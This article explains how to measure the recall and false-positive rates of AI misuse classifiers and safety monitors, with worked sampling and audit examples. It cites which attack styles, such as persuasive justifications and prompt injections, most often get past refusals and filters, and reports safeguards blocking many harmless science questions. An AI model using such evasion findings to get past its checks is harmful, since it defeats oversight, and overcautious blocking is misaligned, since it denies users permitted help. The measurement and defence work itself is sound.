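In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) illustrate how much recall can differ between types of request. They treated the refusals of 15 open models as a detector and tested it on harmful requests that other researchers had reworded. The typical model refused 65% of requests with changes such as slang or misspellings, but only 5% of those wrapped in a persuasive justification. A test set with nine requests of the first type for every one of the second would give a recall of about 59%, and the reverse mix about 11%.

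Invented positives can bias recall in either direction. Kang and colleagues' prompts each explicitly violate a stated rule, whereas a real user may hide their purpose, so recall on these prompts could be too high. Red-teamers are paid to get past the classifier and probably send harder requests than most real offenders do, so recall on their requests could be too low.

Success rates on red-team attempts are also hard to interpret, because many of the attempts may not get a harmful answer even from a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues ran a 10% sample of the queries from their red-teaming programme against several versions of the system. With both classifiers running, 0.5% of the queries got a harmful answer. But a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16%, probably because red-teamers had watered down their questions to avoid the classifiers.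 The system therefore let through about 3% of the queries that could have worked.

### What an earlier classifier missed

Real positives often come from the log of an existing classifier. Reviewers check the flagged requests and save the ones they confirm as harmful as a test set. In the running example, this test set contains the 1,000 harmful requests that the classifier caught and none of the 500 it missed.

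Suppose a developer then tests a new classifier that catches 95% of those 1,000 requests and would also catch 20% of the 500 missed ones.

| | Requests the old one caught (1,000) | Requests the old one missed (500) | All 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| New classifier | 95% | 20% | 70% |

The developer sees only the first column. The new classifier appears to have 95% recall when it really has 70%. It also appears worse than the old one, which has 100% recall on the misuse it caught itself, so the developer might reject the new classifier even though it stops more misuse.

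The bias is largest when the old and new systems make similar mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that two fine-tuned text classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts more similarly than a text classifier and a probe did. A test set collected using one text classifier would therefore tend to favour another text classifier over a probe, regardless of which performs better on real traffic.

Mishra and colleagues' results show that the same problem arises when positives are collected from refusals instead of flags. One monitor they tested, a version of Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Using the activations just before the model's reply, it caught 94% of the harmful prompts the model had refused, 18% of those the model had answered, and about 44% of all harmful prompts. An evaluator who had collected positives from the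 model's refusals would have reported 94% recall, even though the monitor added little to what the model already did.

Even a labelling assistant can have this effect. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) describe their benchmark BELLS in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. They had the language model GPT-4 sort prompts by harmfulness, and people then checked those it had called borderline or harmful. People may never have checked the harmful prompts that GPT-4 took for benign. The researchers knew that this could help GPT-4, which they also tested as a classifier, so they kept a separate set for it. Other language models that tend to miss the same harmful prompts could still have benefited.

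### Correcting scores for a changed prevalence

Developers often train on balanced data because a classifier that sees 6,666 harmless requests for every harmful one may learn little about harm. Making copies of the harmful items has nearly the same effect on the scores. A score of 0.99 then means a 99% chance of harm in a world where half of all requests are harmful. To convert it to traffic:

1. Turn the score into odds. Here 0.99 / 0.01 = 99.
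2. Divide by the odds of harm in the training data, which are 1 for balanced data.
3. Multiply by the odds of harm in traffic, 0.00015 / 0.99985, which gives 0.0149.
4. Turn the odds back into a probability: 0.0149 / 1.0149, or about 1.5%.

So a request with a score of 0.99 is almost certainly harmless. It would need a score of about 0.99985 to have an even chance of being harmful.

The correction keeps requests in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUC or recall at a given false-positive rate. An operator who sets the threshold by counting flags on real traffic doesn't need it. It matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for example to decide which accounts to investigate, or combines scores from classifiers trained at different ratios.

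The correction also rests on two assumptions. The scores must have been accurate probabilities on the training data, and harmful and harmless requests must each look the same in traffic as they did in training. Kang and colleagues doubted the first assumption for language-model classifiers because they found no clear evidence that token probabilities are calibrated. They therefore reported only yes-or-no decisions. The second assumption fails whenever the harmful training examples are synthetic. An auditor could test the corrected scores on labelled traffic, but would need hundreds of labels for requests that scored near 0.99 before correction to distinguish a 1.5% chance of harm from, say, 4%.

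### Thirty requests per category

Enrichment usually aims for a minimum number of items in each harm category. BELLS has 990 ordinary prompts spread over three levels of harmfulness and 11 categories, so each category has about 30 harmful prompts. A commercial filter from Lakera caught 90.0% of the prompts about malware and hacking, presumably 27 of 30.

If a classifier catches 27 of 30 prompts, the exact 95% interval for its recall is about 73% to 98%. The interval contains every true recall at which the chance of catching 27 or more and the chance of catching 27 or fewer are both at least 2.5%. All six general-purpose language models in the study caught 100% of the prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the interval for 30 out of 30 still extends down to 88%. These intervals also assume that the 30 prompts are independent, and the effective sample size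 is smaller when prompts are written from one template.

Differences between systems are just as uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught all the malware prompts, three more than Lakera's filter. Even if the two systems were equally good, there would be a one-in-four chance that the same system caught all three prompts on which they disagreed.

Small samples are even more misleading when a developer looks for the weakest category. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 90% in all 11 categories. With 30 prompts in each, there is a 57% chance that measured recall will be 80% or less in at least one category, and the developer could spend months fixing a weakness that doesn't exist. Some gaps in BELLS are too big to explain this way. GPT-4 caught 30% of the harmful prompts in the "expert advice" category and at least 70% in every other. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures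 are out of date.

In the study's ranking table, a filter called LLM Guard has a detection rate of 79.9%, but its rate never exceeds 3.3% in the table by category. No average of those category rates could be 79.9%, so either the two tables count different things or one contains an error. This discrepancy is a reason to read the study's overall scores carefully.

### Averaging over categories or over traffic

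An evaluator has to choose weights to combine results from several categories into one number. GPT-4's average recall in BELLS was 85% when every category counted equally. Its recall would be about 60% on a service where half of the harmful requests sought expert advice and the rest were spread evenly over the other ten categories.

The choice can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, 1,480 of the harmful requests concern fraud and 20 concern biological weapons. In the last row, a weapons request counts as 1,000 times as damaging as a fraud request.

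| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on fraud | 70% | 60% |
| Recall on biological weapons | 40% | 90% |
| Average over traffic | 69.6% | 60.4% |
| Average over categories | 55% | 75% |
| Average weighted by damage | 42.1% | 87.9% |

As with campaigns, the average over traffic suits harms that add up across requests, and it doesn't depend on how requests are grouped. The table shows its weakness, since A could miss every request about biological weapons and still beat B on this average.

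Averaging recall over categories gives a rare harm as much weight as a common one, but the result depends on how the categories are drawn up. If the evaluator split fraud into four categories with the same recall, A would average 64% and B 66%, and B's lead would shrink from 20 points to 2. The list can also include things that a classifier's developer never meant it to catch. LlamaGuard 4 had a recall of 3.8% on Kang and colleagues' prompts based on the EU AI Act, compared with 75.9% on cybersecurity. The gap may partly reflect a difference between Meta's definition of harm and the Act's.

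Weighting by damage comes closest to what an operator wants to know, but the factor of 1,000 is a guess. B's score of 87.9% depends almost entirely on 20 requests, and the exact interval for those requests runs from 68% to 99%. Severity also varies within a category. Kang and colleagues found that classifiers withstood attacks better on high-severity risks, so filling a category with the most severe examples may make the classifier look more robust than it is.

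If one category is much more serious than the rest, it seems better to report its recall separately, with a confidence interval, than to argue about weights. The average over traffic can then cover the other categories.

### The harmless half of the test set

Evaluators usually put less thought into the harmless items than the harmful ones, although the harmless items determine the false-positive rate and so affect precision at least as much. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on four harmless sets in January 2025. The last column shows the precision each result would imply if recall were 95% and 0.015% of requests were harmful.

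| Harmless set | Share blocked | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% | 3.6% |
| MMLU chemistry (school and college exam questions) | 1.50% | 0.9% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| GPQA chemistry (very hard graduate-level questions) | 26.05% | 0.05% |

The figures for Claude.ai and WildChat count only refusals beyond those the model would have made without classifiers. The implied precision differs by a factor of about 65 between the top and bottom rows, even though the classifiers and harmful requests are the same. The Claude.ai figure shows how often the system blocks an average user, while the GPQA figure is a better guide for a research chemist. The researchers suggest that the mistakes on GPQA came from the classifiers' limited ability in advanced chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them.

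An informal test of Claude Fable 5 on the personal website seconds0 shows how much a pooled rate can depend on the choice of subjects. The model's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless MMLU questions, or 36%. They blocked all 15 on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology and none on computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Replacing philosophy with another biology subject would have raised the total considerably. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology is uncertain, since chance alone would produce a gap of four questions about one time in ten.

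Researchers often compare classifiers at the same false-positive rate, but two classifiers with the same rate on one harmless set can have different rates on another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%.

Mishra and colleagues studied this more systematically. Their harmless prompts were of two kinds. In 236 of them a language model had inserted violent or criminal-sounding words into an ordinary request, such as one for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The other 300 were harmless questions in the style of a jailbreak, for instance a question about Stephen Hawking inside a fictitious system upgrade. The method had three steps:

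1. Count how many harmless prompts the model itself refuses. The median was 4.5%.
2. Set each monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly that many.
3. Compare the share of harmful prompts that the monitor catches with the share that the model refuses, which was 32%.

The table gives the monitor's median gain over the model's refusals, in percentage points, when the researchers set the threshold using all the harmless prompts or only one kind.

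| Monitor | All harmless prompts | Jailbreak-style only | Alarming words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | +7.4 | +9.5 | +11.4 |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | −2.0 | −7.9 | +47.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (a separate text classifier) | +6.8 | +6.4 | +3.1 |

The probe has the worst result in two columns and the best, by a wide margin, in the third. Its developers had trained it on harmless prompts that sound alarming, so it had learned to give such prompts low scores. When those were the only harmless prompts in the test, the threshold could be very low, and the probe caught many more attacks. At that threshold it also flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 4% for the model's refusals. Researchers who tested only on harmless prompts with alarming words could have accurately reported a large improvement without seeing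 these false positives.

The threshold for each model depended on only about 24 flagged prompts, and nobody checked the alarming prompts by hand, so the exact gains are uncertain. But a 47-point gap in one column with a loss in the other is unlikely to be noise. Neither kind of prompt resembles ordinary traffic, so the study doesn't show which monitor would work best in deployment.

### What the published figures measure

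Developers nearly always measure recall and false positives on different populations. Sharma and colleagues found that their system stopped 95% of synthetic attacks and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in real conversations. They also chose their thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives. If that dataset included the held-out attacks, the 95% figure is slightly too high.

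Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate of the January 2026 successor system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. Some of those flags may have been correct. The evidence that the system catches attacks comes from paid red-teamers, who made about 198,000 attempts and found one "high-risk vulnerability". This is an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

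The older two-classifier design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, so the new rate is about a quarter of the old one. That comparison is weak because there are so few events. If both systems had the same true rate, the newer one would still show one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. The number of attempts is also a poor denominator, since one red-teamer's attempts are not independent trials. A rate per attempt also differs from recall, because most failed attempts would have failed for some other reason.

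System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, sometimes report on the classifier separately. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists miss rates for the input filter of 3% on requests about restricted biology and 0% on requests about restricted chemistry, to the nearest percent. These rates rose to 20% and 12% when the testers added a prompt injection, text meant to override the system's instructions. The table doesn't include a false-positive rate. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes the filter as refusing "almost all direct requests" on these subjects. "Direct" presumably excludes jailbreaks and injections, where the earlier filter did much worse.

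Citing Anthropic's system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the share of FrontierBench benchmark tasks that triggered safety classifiers fell from 42% to 5% for Claude Opus 5. Because these are benchmark tasks, the rate mostly measures how often the classifiers interrupt legitimate work. He adds that measures of robustness to attack changed little, which is some evidence that Anthropic didn't get the improvement just by raising the threshold for flagging.

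## How can missed requests be counted when almost all traffic is harmless?

An operator who reviews every flagged request learns the classifier's precision but not its recall. In the running example, reviewers would find the same 1,000 harmful requests, and the same 10% precision, if the classifier had missed 50,000 others instead of 500. To learn recall, someone also has to read requests that the classifier passed.

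Only about one in 20,000 of those requests is harmful, so a random sample of 3,000 has an 86% chance of containing no harmful requests. If it contains none, the estimated recall is 100%. But by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of passed requests could still be harmful. That would be 9,990 misses, so reviewers can conclude only that recall is above 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,990), or about 9%. If the sample contains one harmful request, that request represents 3,330 misses, and the estimate falls to 23%. No sample of this size can produce an estimate close to the true recall of 66.7%.

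More labels would help, but a random sample would need about 1.9 million of them to estimate the number of misses to within 20%. At one minute each, labeling them would take one full-time reviewer roughly 16 years.

### Sampling weights

Auditors can do better by reading more of the requests that are likely to be misses. They then have to correct for having done so. If πᵢ is the probability that request *i* enters the sample, its sampling weight is *w*ᵢ = 1/πᵢ, the number of requests it stands for. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the classifier flagged the request and 0 if it didn't. The estimate of recall is

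*R̂* = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

Estimated recall is the estimated number of harmful requests that the classifier caught divided by the estimated number of all harmful requests. Reviewers in the example read every flagged request, so each one has a weight of 1.

The method works only if every request has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running conversations with AI models, stored the group from which it drew each message and kept that record even when later checks suggested a different group. It also includes 373 messages found by searching for a particular kind, but excludes them from every rate that describes traffic, because a pooled rate would describe neither the traffic nor the search results. An auditor should do the same with harmful requests found through a tip or a keyword search, because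 their correct weight is unknown.

### Reading more of the high-scoring requests

Stratified sampling divides the requests into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. The classifier's score is an obvious way to divide them, since many misses probably fall just below the threshold. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring passed requests contain 400 of the 500 misses, and the other 9,940,000 contain 100. The auditor again has 3,000 labels, and uses 2,000 on the high-scoring group and 1,000 on the rest.

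1. Each label in the high-scoring group has a weight of 50,000 / 2,000 = 25. The sample will contain about 16 harmful requests, which stand for 400 misses.
2. Each label in the large group has a weight of 9,940. The sample has a 99% chance of containing no harmful requests, which gives an estimate of zero misses.
3. Estimated recall is 1,000 / (1,000 + 400), or 71%.

This estimate is much closer to the truth than 100%, but the guarantee is weaker. If 1,000 labels from the large group reveal no harm, the group could still contain 0.3% × 9,940,000 = 29,820 misses, so the review can't rule out a recall of just over 3%. If one of the labeled requests is harmful, it adds 9,940 to the estimated misses and lowers estimated recall to 9%. The method is unbiased because this 1% chance of greatly overestimating misses brings the average estimate over many repetitions to 500, although nearly every audit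 gives about 400.

A standard formula for dividing labels between groups makes each group's share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) includes it in a proposal for measuring recall on social media. For a rare outcome, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the outcome's rate. Here the products are about 4,450 for the high-scoring group and 31,500 for the rest, so the high-scoring group gets only 12% of the labels even though it contains most of the misses.

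| Labels in the high-scoring group / the rest | Typical estimate of recall | Standard error of the miss count | Lowest recall not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups, 3,000 at random | 100% | 1,290 | 9% |
| 2,000 / 1,000 | 71% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 370 / 2,630 | 71% | 660 | 8% |

The last column adds 400 misses in the high-scoring group to the 95% bound for the large one. The third design looks best in the table, but its estimate for the high-scoring group rests on about three harmful requests, each of which represents 135 misses. The right split depends on whether the auditor mainly wants to track misses near the threshold or to rule out a large number of misses far below it. To bring the bound for the large group down to 500 misses, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 of its requests without finding any harm, and there is a 45% chance that they would find some.

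The formula also requires each group's rate of harmful items, which nobody knows in advance. Wei and colleagues estimate these rates from a pilot sample, adding one imaginary harmful and one imaginary harmless item to each group so that no estimate is zero. This works at the prevalence they studied, which was a few percent. In the example, a pilot of 50 labels per group would most likely find no harmful items in either group, so both would get an estimated rate of 1/52. The formula would then divide the 3,000 labels by group size alone, giving the high-scoring group 15.

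Stratified sampling helps more clearly when the target is less rare. Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, tested it for a language model that picks out paragraphs about wages, which make up roughly 7% of the paragraphs in the Reserve Bank of Australia's notes on meetings with firms. They simulated 1,000 audits of 600 labels each. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, rather than 600 at random, cut the spread of estimated recall from 0.034 to 0.014. The paper reports these figures as variances, but 0.034 is about the standard deviation expected from a random sample with some 42 relevant paragraphs. If the figures are standard deviations, random sampling would have needed about six times as many labels to match the precision of stratified sampling.

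The paper also gives a formula that computes *F*₁ in each band and then averages the results, weighted by band size. The same method gives the wrong answer for recall. When the bands come from the classifier's own score, recall is 100% in every band above the threshold and 0% in every band below it, so the average is just the flag rate, which is 0.1% in the running example. To estimate recall correctly, an auditor has to add up the weighted counts across bands before dividing. Gray and colleagues' simulation presumably did this, since its average recall of 0.951 was close to the true 0.950.

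### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each request its own chance of selection, rather than giving every request in a group the same chance. If the auditor makes *n* draws and picks request *i* with probability *q*ᵢ on each draw, then each time that request is drawn and found to be a miss, it adds 1/(*nq*ᵢ) to the estimated total. For estimating recall, the best *q*ᵢ for a passed request is proportional to the square root of its probability of being harmful. A request with a 1% chance of harm should therefore be ten times as likely to be drawn as one with a 0.01% chance.

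Those probabilities have to come from the classifier's scores, which may be wrong. A new kind of jailbreak could score close to zero, which would give it almost no chance of selection and a very large weight if selected. Auditors can reduce this problem by flattening the scores, for example by sampling requests in proportion to the square root or fourth root of the score.

An auditor can also combine the two methods by fixing the number of labels in each group, which guarantees coverage, and using the scores to choose requests within it. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested the combination on six datasets. One belongs to their employer, Amazon, and none involves misuse. For each dataset, they hid the labels, revealed a limited number according to each method, and measured how far the estimated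 error rate was from the true one. They repeated this 250 to 1,000 times.

The table shows efficiency relative to random sampling. A value of 9 means random sampling would need about nine times as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

| Dataset | True error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Amazon's own data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
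| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Digits (a smaller set) | 3.8% | 80 | not shown | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 18.8% | 750 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The gains are largest where errors are rarest, which is encouraging for evaluating misuse classifiers. The combination did clearly worse than plain importance sampling only on Digits. It also did slightly worse on CIFAR10 and the larger Amazon sample, but those differences are well within the margins of error. On MNIST, a method that updates the draw probabilities as labels come in did better still, at 10.3. But the table shows only selected settings from a larger grid of groupings and score transformations, and an auditor with one budget has to choose a setting without seeing how the others would have done.

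The study estimates the overall error rate, which limits what it can show about misuse. In the running example, 9,000 of the 9,500 errors are false positives. If the classifier caught 500 harmful requests instead of 1,000, recall would halve, but the error rate would rise only from 0.095% to 0.1%. A sample designed to estimate overall error would use most of its labels on requests that don't help count misses.

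The method also gives each group labels in proportion to its size. If the groups were based on score, the 50,000 most suspicious requests would again get 15 labels. It would make more sense to group requests by something else, such as product or language, and use the score to guide sampling within each group.

An older study, *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021), did estimate a ratio, the *F*₁ of image classifiers for categories that make up 0.1% of a dataset or less. Its algorithm starts with ten labels and doubles the batch each round. After each round, it uses all the labels so far to convert the classifier's scores into probabilities, which it then uses to choose the next batch. In tests on 1,000 categories in about a million images, it reached a mean squared error below 0.01, a typical error of up to 0.1 in *F*₁, with fewer than 100 labels. Labels chosen for one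 classifier could also be used to estimate *F*₁ for two others, with at most double the squared error, so an operator could probably reuse an audit sample when replacing a classifier with a similar one.

However, the algorithm samples only from the top of the score ranking. In the running example, its first round would cover the 60,000 highest-scoring requests, and its eighth, after about 2,550 labels, would cover 270,000, still under 3% of traffic. Poms and colleagues accept that this can miss some false negatives, and found that the steadier estimate more than made up for it. This trade-off is reasonable for photographs, where a missed baby stroller usually still looks somewhat like a stroller. But people who misuse a model are trying to look harmless, so their requests may well score too low to be sampled.

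### Recall under the Digital Services Act

Social media companies face the same counting problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argued that regulators should read this as precision and recall, neither of which plain accuracy shows. Precision reflects wrongful removals, which interfere with freedom of expression, while recall reflects illegal posts left up, which may harm people whom the law protects from discrimination. Wei and colleagues preferred stratified to random sampling because of the cost of evaluation, which they argued matters legally because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business.

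A test of the idea used a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten words. It was run on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with 94% for a filter that removed nothing, and its recall was only 33%. A second classifier then sorted the remaining comments into groups, which were used in simulations to estimate how many toxic comments the filter had missed. The best sampling designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling, though the worst designs saved no labels.

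Wei and colleagues also tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit forums, labelling 50 comments in each of eight score groups. Stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. Estimated recall ranged from 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. These estimates are upper limits, because they had no text for many of the removed comments and counted every removal as correct. The legal forum's figure is probably the most inflated, since its moderators remove many comments for being off topic.

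The published margins for Reddit look too narrow. In the legal forum, 1.5% of the remaining comments were personal attacks, which is consistent with six attacks in 400 labeled comments. The paper gives this figure a margin of ±0.25 percentage points, but by its own calculation, a margin that small would require about 5,000 labels. If the labels are treated as a simple random sample, six attacks in 400 are compatible with a recall from 72% to 94%, while the paper reports 81% to 86%.

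The law has since moved towards the proposal, though there is no evidence that the proposal caused the change. A 2023 draft of the reporting templates would have required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), requires separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system, such as a classifier. Providers had to start collecting data in this form on 1 July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*.

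The instructions don't specify a sampling method, a sample size or a margin of error. They also call for recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if taken literally, because the misses are in the content that stayed up. Platforms have to explain and justify each indicator in a separate column, so a careful reader may be able to tell which platforms sampled visible posts. Two platforms that both report a recall of 90% could still have measured different things.

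### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful, that would be a very low error rate for ambiguous text. Among the 9,000 harmless requests that the classifier flagged, they would make nine errors, which would hardly change precision. Among the requests it passed, they would wrongly count about 9,990 harmless ones as misses, twenty times the number of real misses, and measured recall would fall from 66.7% to about 9%.

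In the stratified design, the 1,000 labels from the large group have a 63% chance of including at least one such mistake, and each mistake adds 9,940 misses to the estimate. The audit will therefore most likely produce an alarming result caused entirely by reviewer error.

The obvious remedy is to review every apparent miss a second time, which takes little work because there are so few. If the second reviewer also wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless requests as misuse, independently of the first, only about ten false misses remain in the whole log. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a request that confuses one reviewer will often confuse another. If the second reviewer repeats 30% of the first one's mistakes, about 3,000 false misses remain. When an apparent miss comes from the large group, its label has a large effect on the estimate, so it is worth having several experts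 examine the request and write down their reasons.

Rechecking only the requests that reviewers counted as misses won't find the harmful ones they marked harmless. If reviewers overlook the same share of harmful requests among those the classifier flagged and those it passed, estimated recall doesn't change. But the passed requests may be better disguised, so reviewers may overlook more of them. Suppose the classifier flagged 1,000 harmful requests and passed 500, a recall of 67%. If reviewers overlook 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, they will count 900 catches and 300 misses and report a recall of 75%. Auditors can reduce this bias by mixing flagged and passed requests and hiding the scores, and can measure it by having someone reread a sample of the requests marked harmless.

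When the reviewers' error rates are known, a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects for them. Let *Se* be the share of harmful requests that reviewers mark as harmful, *Sp* the share of harmless requests that they mark as harmless, and *q* the share that they mark as harmful overall. If the true share is *p*, then

*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

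With *Se* at 90% and *Sp* at 99.9%, reviewers who read all 9,990,000 passed requests would mark 0.1045% of them as harmful, and the formula would correctly convert this rate to 500 misses. But the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in *Sp* causes a large error in the result. An auditor would get 1,611 misses by assuming that *Sp* was 99.91%, or −611 by assuming it was 99.89%. Measuring *Sp* to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 requests known to be harmless.

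The formula works far better where harm is less rare. In the example's high-scoring group, where 0.8% of requests are harmful, the same two mistakes about *Sp* would give 406 or 394 misses instead of 400. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses this approach to count police crash reports that mention a pregnant person or harm to a fetus. A keyword search picks out likely reports, a model classifies them, and the correction applies only to the search results, where 78% of reports are true cases. The paper warns that a corrected count "becomes meaningless" across all reports, where the rate is nearer one in a thousand. To account for cases the search missed, the study separately estimates the share of true cases that the search finds. A misuse audit also needs a separate estimate for its large group.

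### Language models as labellers

A language model can read and label millions of requests, more than any team of people could. Its mistakes matter as much as a person's, and the 2025 work on measurement error in such labels found that taking several votes from the same model does little to remove them.

A model's high confidence doesn't reliably show that its label is right either. For each of 14 topics, Gray and colleagues checked ten paragraphs to which their model had given a probability above 90%. The model was right on all ten for wages but on only three of ten for financing conditions, and on 78% overall. Ten paragraphs per topic give only a rough estimate of accuracy, and the model was small by current standards. A newer model would probably do better, but if there is one miss per 20,000 requests, even a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about 20 false positives per miss, is far too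 high for a labeller that makes the final decision.

Gray and colleagues and *Counting the Uncounted* both used the model's scores to decide what people should read. Wei and colleagues explain that this is safe because, if people assign the final labels, a poor sorting model makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

In the running example, suppose a language model reads the 9,940,000 low-scoring requests, marks 90 of the 100 misses as harmful, and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless requests. It would mark about 10,030 requests in total. If people read a random 1,000 of those, they would find about nine misses, each representing about ten marked misses. Including them raises the estimated total from 400 misses to 490 and lowers estimated recall from 71% to 67%, almost exactly the true value.

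The guarantee hardly improves, because more than 9.9 million requests remain outside the pile and the auditor has learned nothing new about them. The example also assumes that the model detects most of what the classifier missed. If both tend to miss the same kinds of requests, for instance because the same company trained them on similar data, the pile will contain few of the misses and the estimate will stay close to 71%. A model from another developer, or one that sees the whole conversation and the AI's answer, is more likely to find them.

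### Weights and campaigns together

The 16 misses that reviewers found in the high-scoring group might come mostly from one campaign. This doesn't matter if the auditor wants the number of misses in this log, because each random draw has the same chance of hitting a miss however the misses are grouped. In that case, the 95% interval for recall near the threshold, excluding the large group, is about 63% to 83%. If the auditor wants to predict recall next month, when other campaigns will be active, the interval also has to account for differences between campaigns.

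The cluster bootstrap does this if it includes all the sampled requests from each campaign it draws and keeps their weights unchanged. Recall in each resample is then the total weight of flagged harmful requests divided by the total weight of all harmful requests.

Suppose one campaign accounts for 200 of the 1,000 catches and 12 of the 16 misses found. Those 12 represent 300 of the estimated 400 misses. Recall is about 89% in draws that leave the campaign out, and 71%, 63% or 58% in draws that include it once, twice or three times. If the other campaigns contribute about the same amount each time, the interval is roughly 58% to 89%.

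Reviewers who find one miss will naturally pull every other request from the same account, and this changes the weights. Suppose they uncover a campaign with ten passed requests, all in the high-scoring group, where each request had a 4% chance of selection. Giving all ten a weight of 25 would count them as 250 misses. But drawing any one of the ten would have revealed the whole campaign, and the chance of that was 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. The correct weight is therefore about 3, and the campaign counts as 30 misses. An auditor who can't calculate these chances should leave the extra requests out of the estimate and use them only to understand the campaign.

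If reviewers found no harmful requests in their sample from the large group, every bootstrap resample of that group will also contain none, so the bootstrap will estimate zero misses there. The auditor therefore has to report the group's bound of 29,820 possible misses next to the interval, even though the bound makes the interval look much less impressive.

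## How should an audit of a misuse classifier be designed?

An audit should start from the claim someone wants to make about the classifier, because the claim determines which requests to sample and how many to label. A claim such as "In June, the classifier missed fewer than 5% of requests for help with biological weapons" can be tested, at least in principle, whereas "The classifier is 95% accurate" is too vague. The steps below are in the order an auditor would carry them out.

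### The protocol

1. Write down the claim before anyone sees a result. It should name the harm categories, the population, the period, the unit (request, account or campaign) and the highest miss rate that the operator will tolerate. It should also settle how to count borderline requests, since an auditor who decides this later can pick the definition that gives the best figures. Someone other than the developer should hold a dated copy. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, tested a system that screens plans for editing genomes, and recorded their criteria in files marked as locked before the results. They point out that the mark is inside the file it vouches for, so it isn't independent evidence of which came first.

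2. Freeze the classifier version, the threshold and everything else that affects the decision. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own system, CASCADE, which looks for hidden or hostile instructions in text before it reaches a language model and its tools. Its documented blocking rule blocked nothing after the first 48 of 5,000 requests, apparently because the component that supplied the thresholds was still warming up until then. Twelve harmful texts that CASCADE blocked early on got only a referral to a reviewer when they appeared again. An auditor should therefore log the score and threshold behind every decision, and feed requests to a system with memory in the order in which they arrived.

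3. Choose a test period that starts after the last training data, with a gap for the delay in getting labels. Otherwise the audit will mostly measure how well the classifier recognises attacks it has already seen.

4. Draw a probability sample of traffic, in which every request has a known chance of selection. Without those chances, the auditor can't weight the results back to real traffic. If the provider doesn't store some customers' requests, nobody can sample them, and the audit should report what share of traffic they make up.

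5. Build a separate curated set for categories too rare to appear in the sample, and never pool its results with the traffic figures. The auditor should check that the classifier can't pass by recognising how the set was made. Two thirds of CASCADE's test corpus consisted of texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, four of them used only for attacks and one only for harmless text. A rule that read nothing but the wrapper caught 73% of all attacks in the corpus with no false positives, while a rule engine with 93 patterns caught 61%. Putting harmful and harmless text in the same wrappers would prevent this.

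6. Link attempts into campaigns before comparing the labels with the classifier's decisions. An auditor who does the linking afterwards could merge twenty embarrassing misses into one campaign, perhaps without meaning to.

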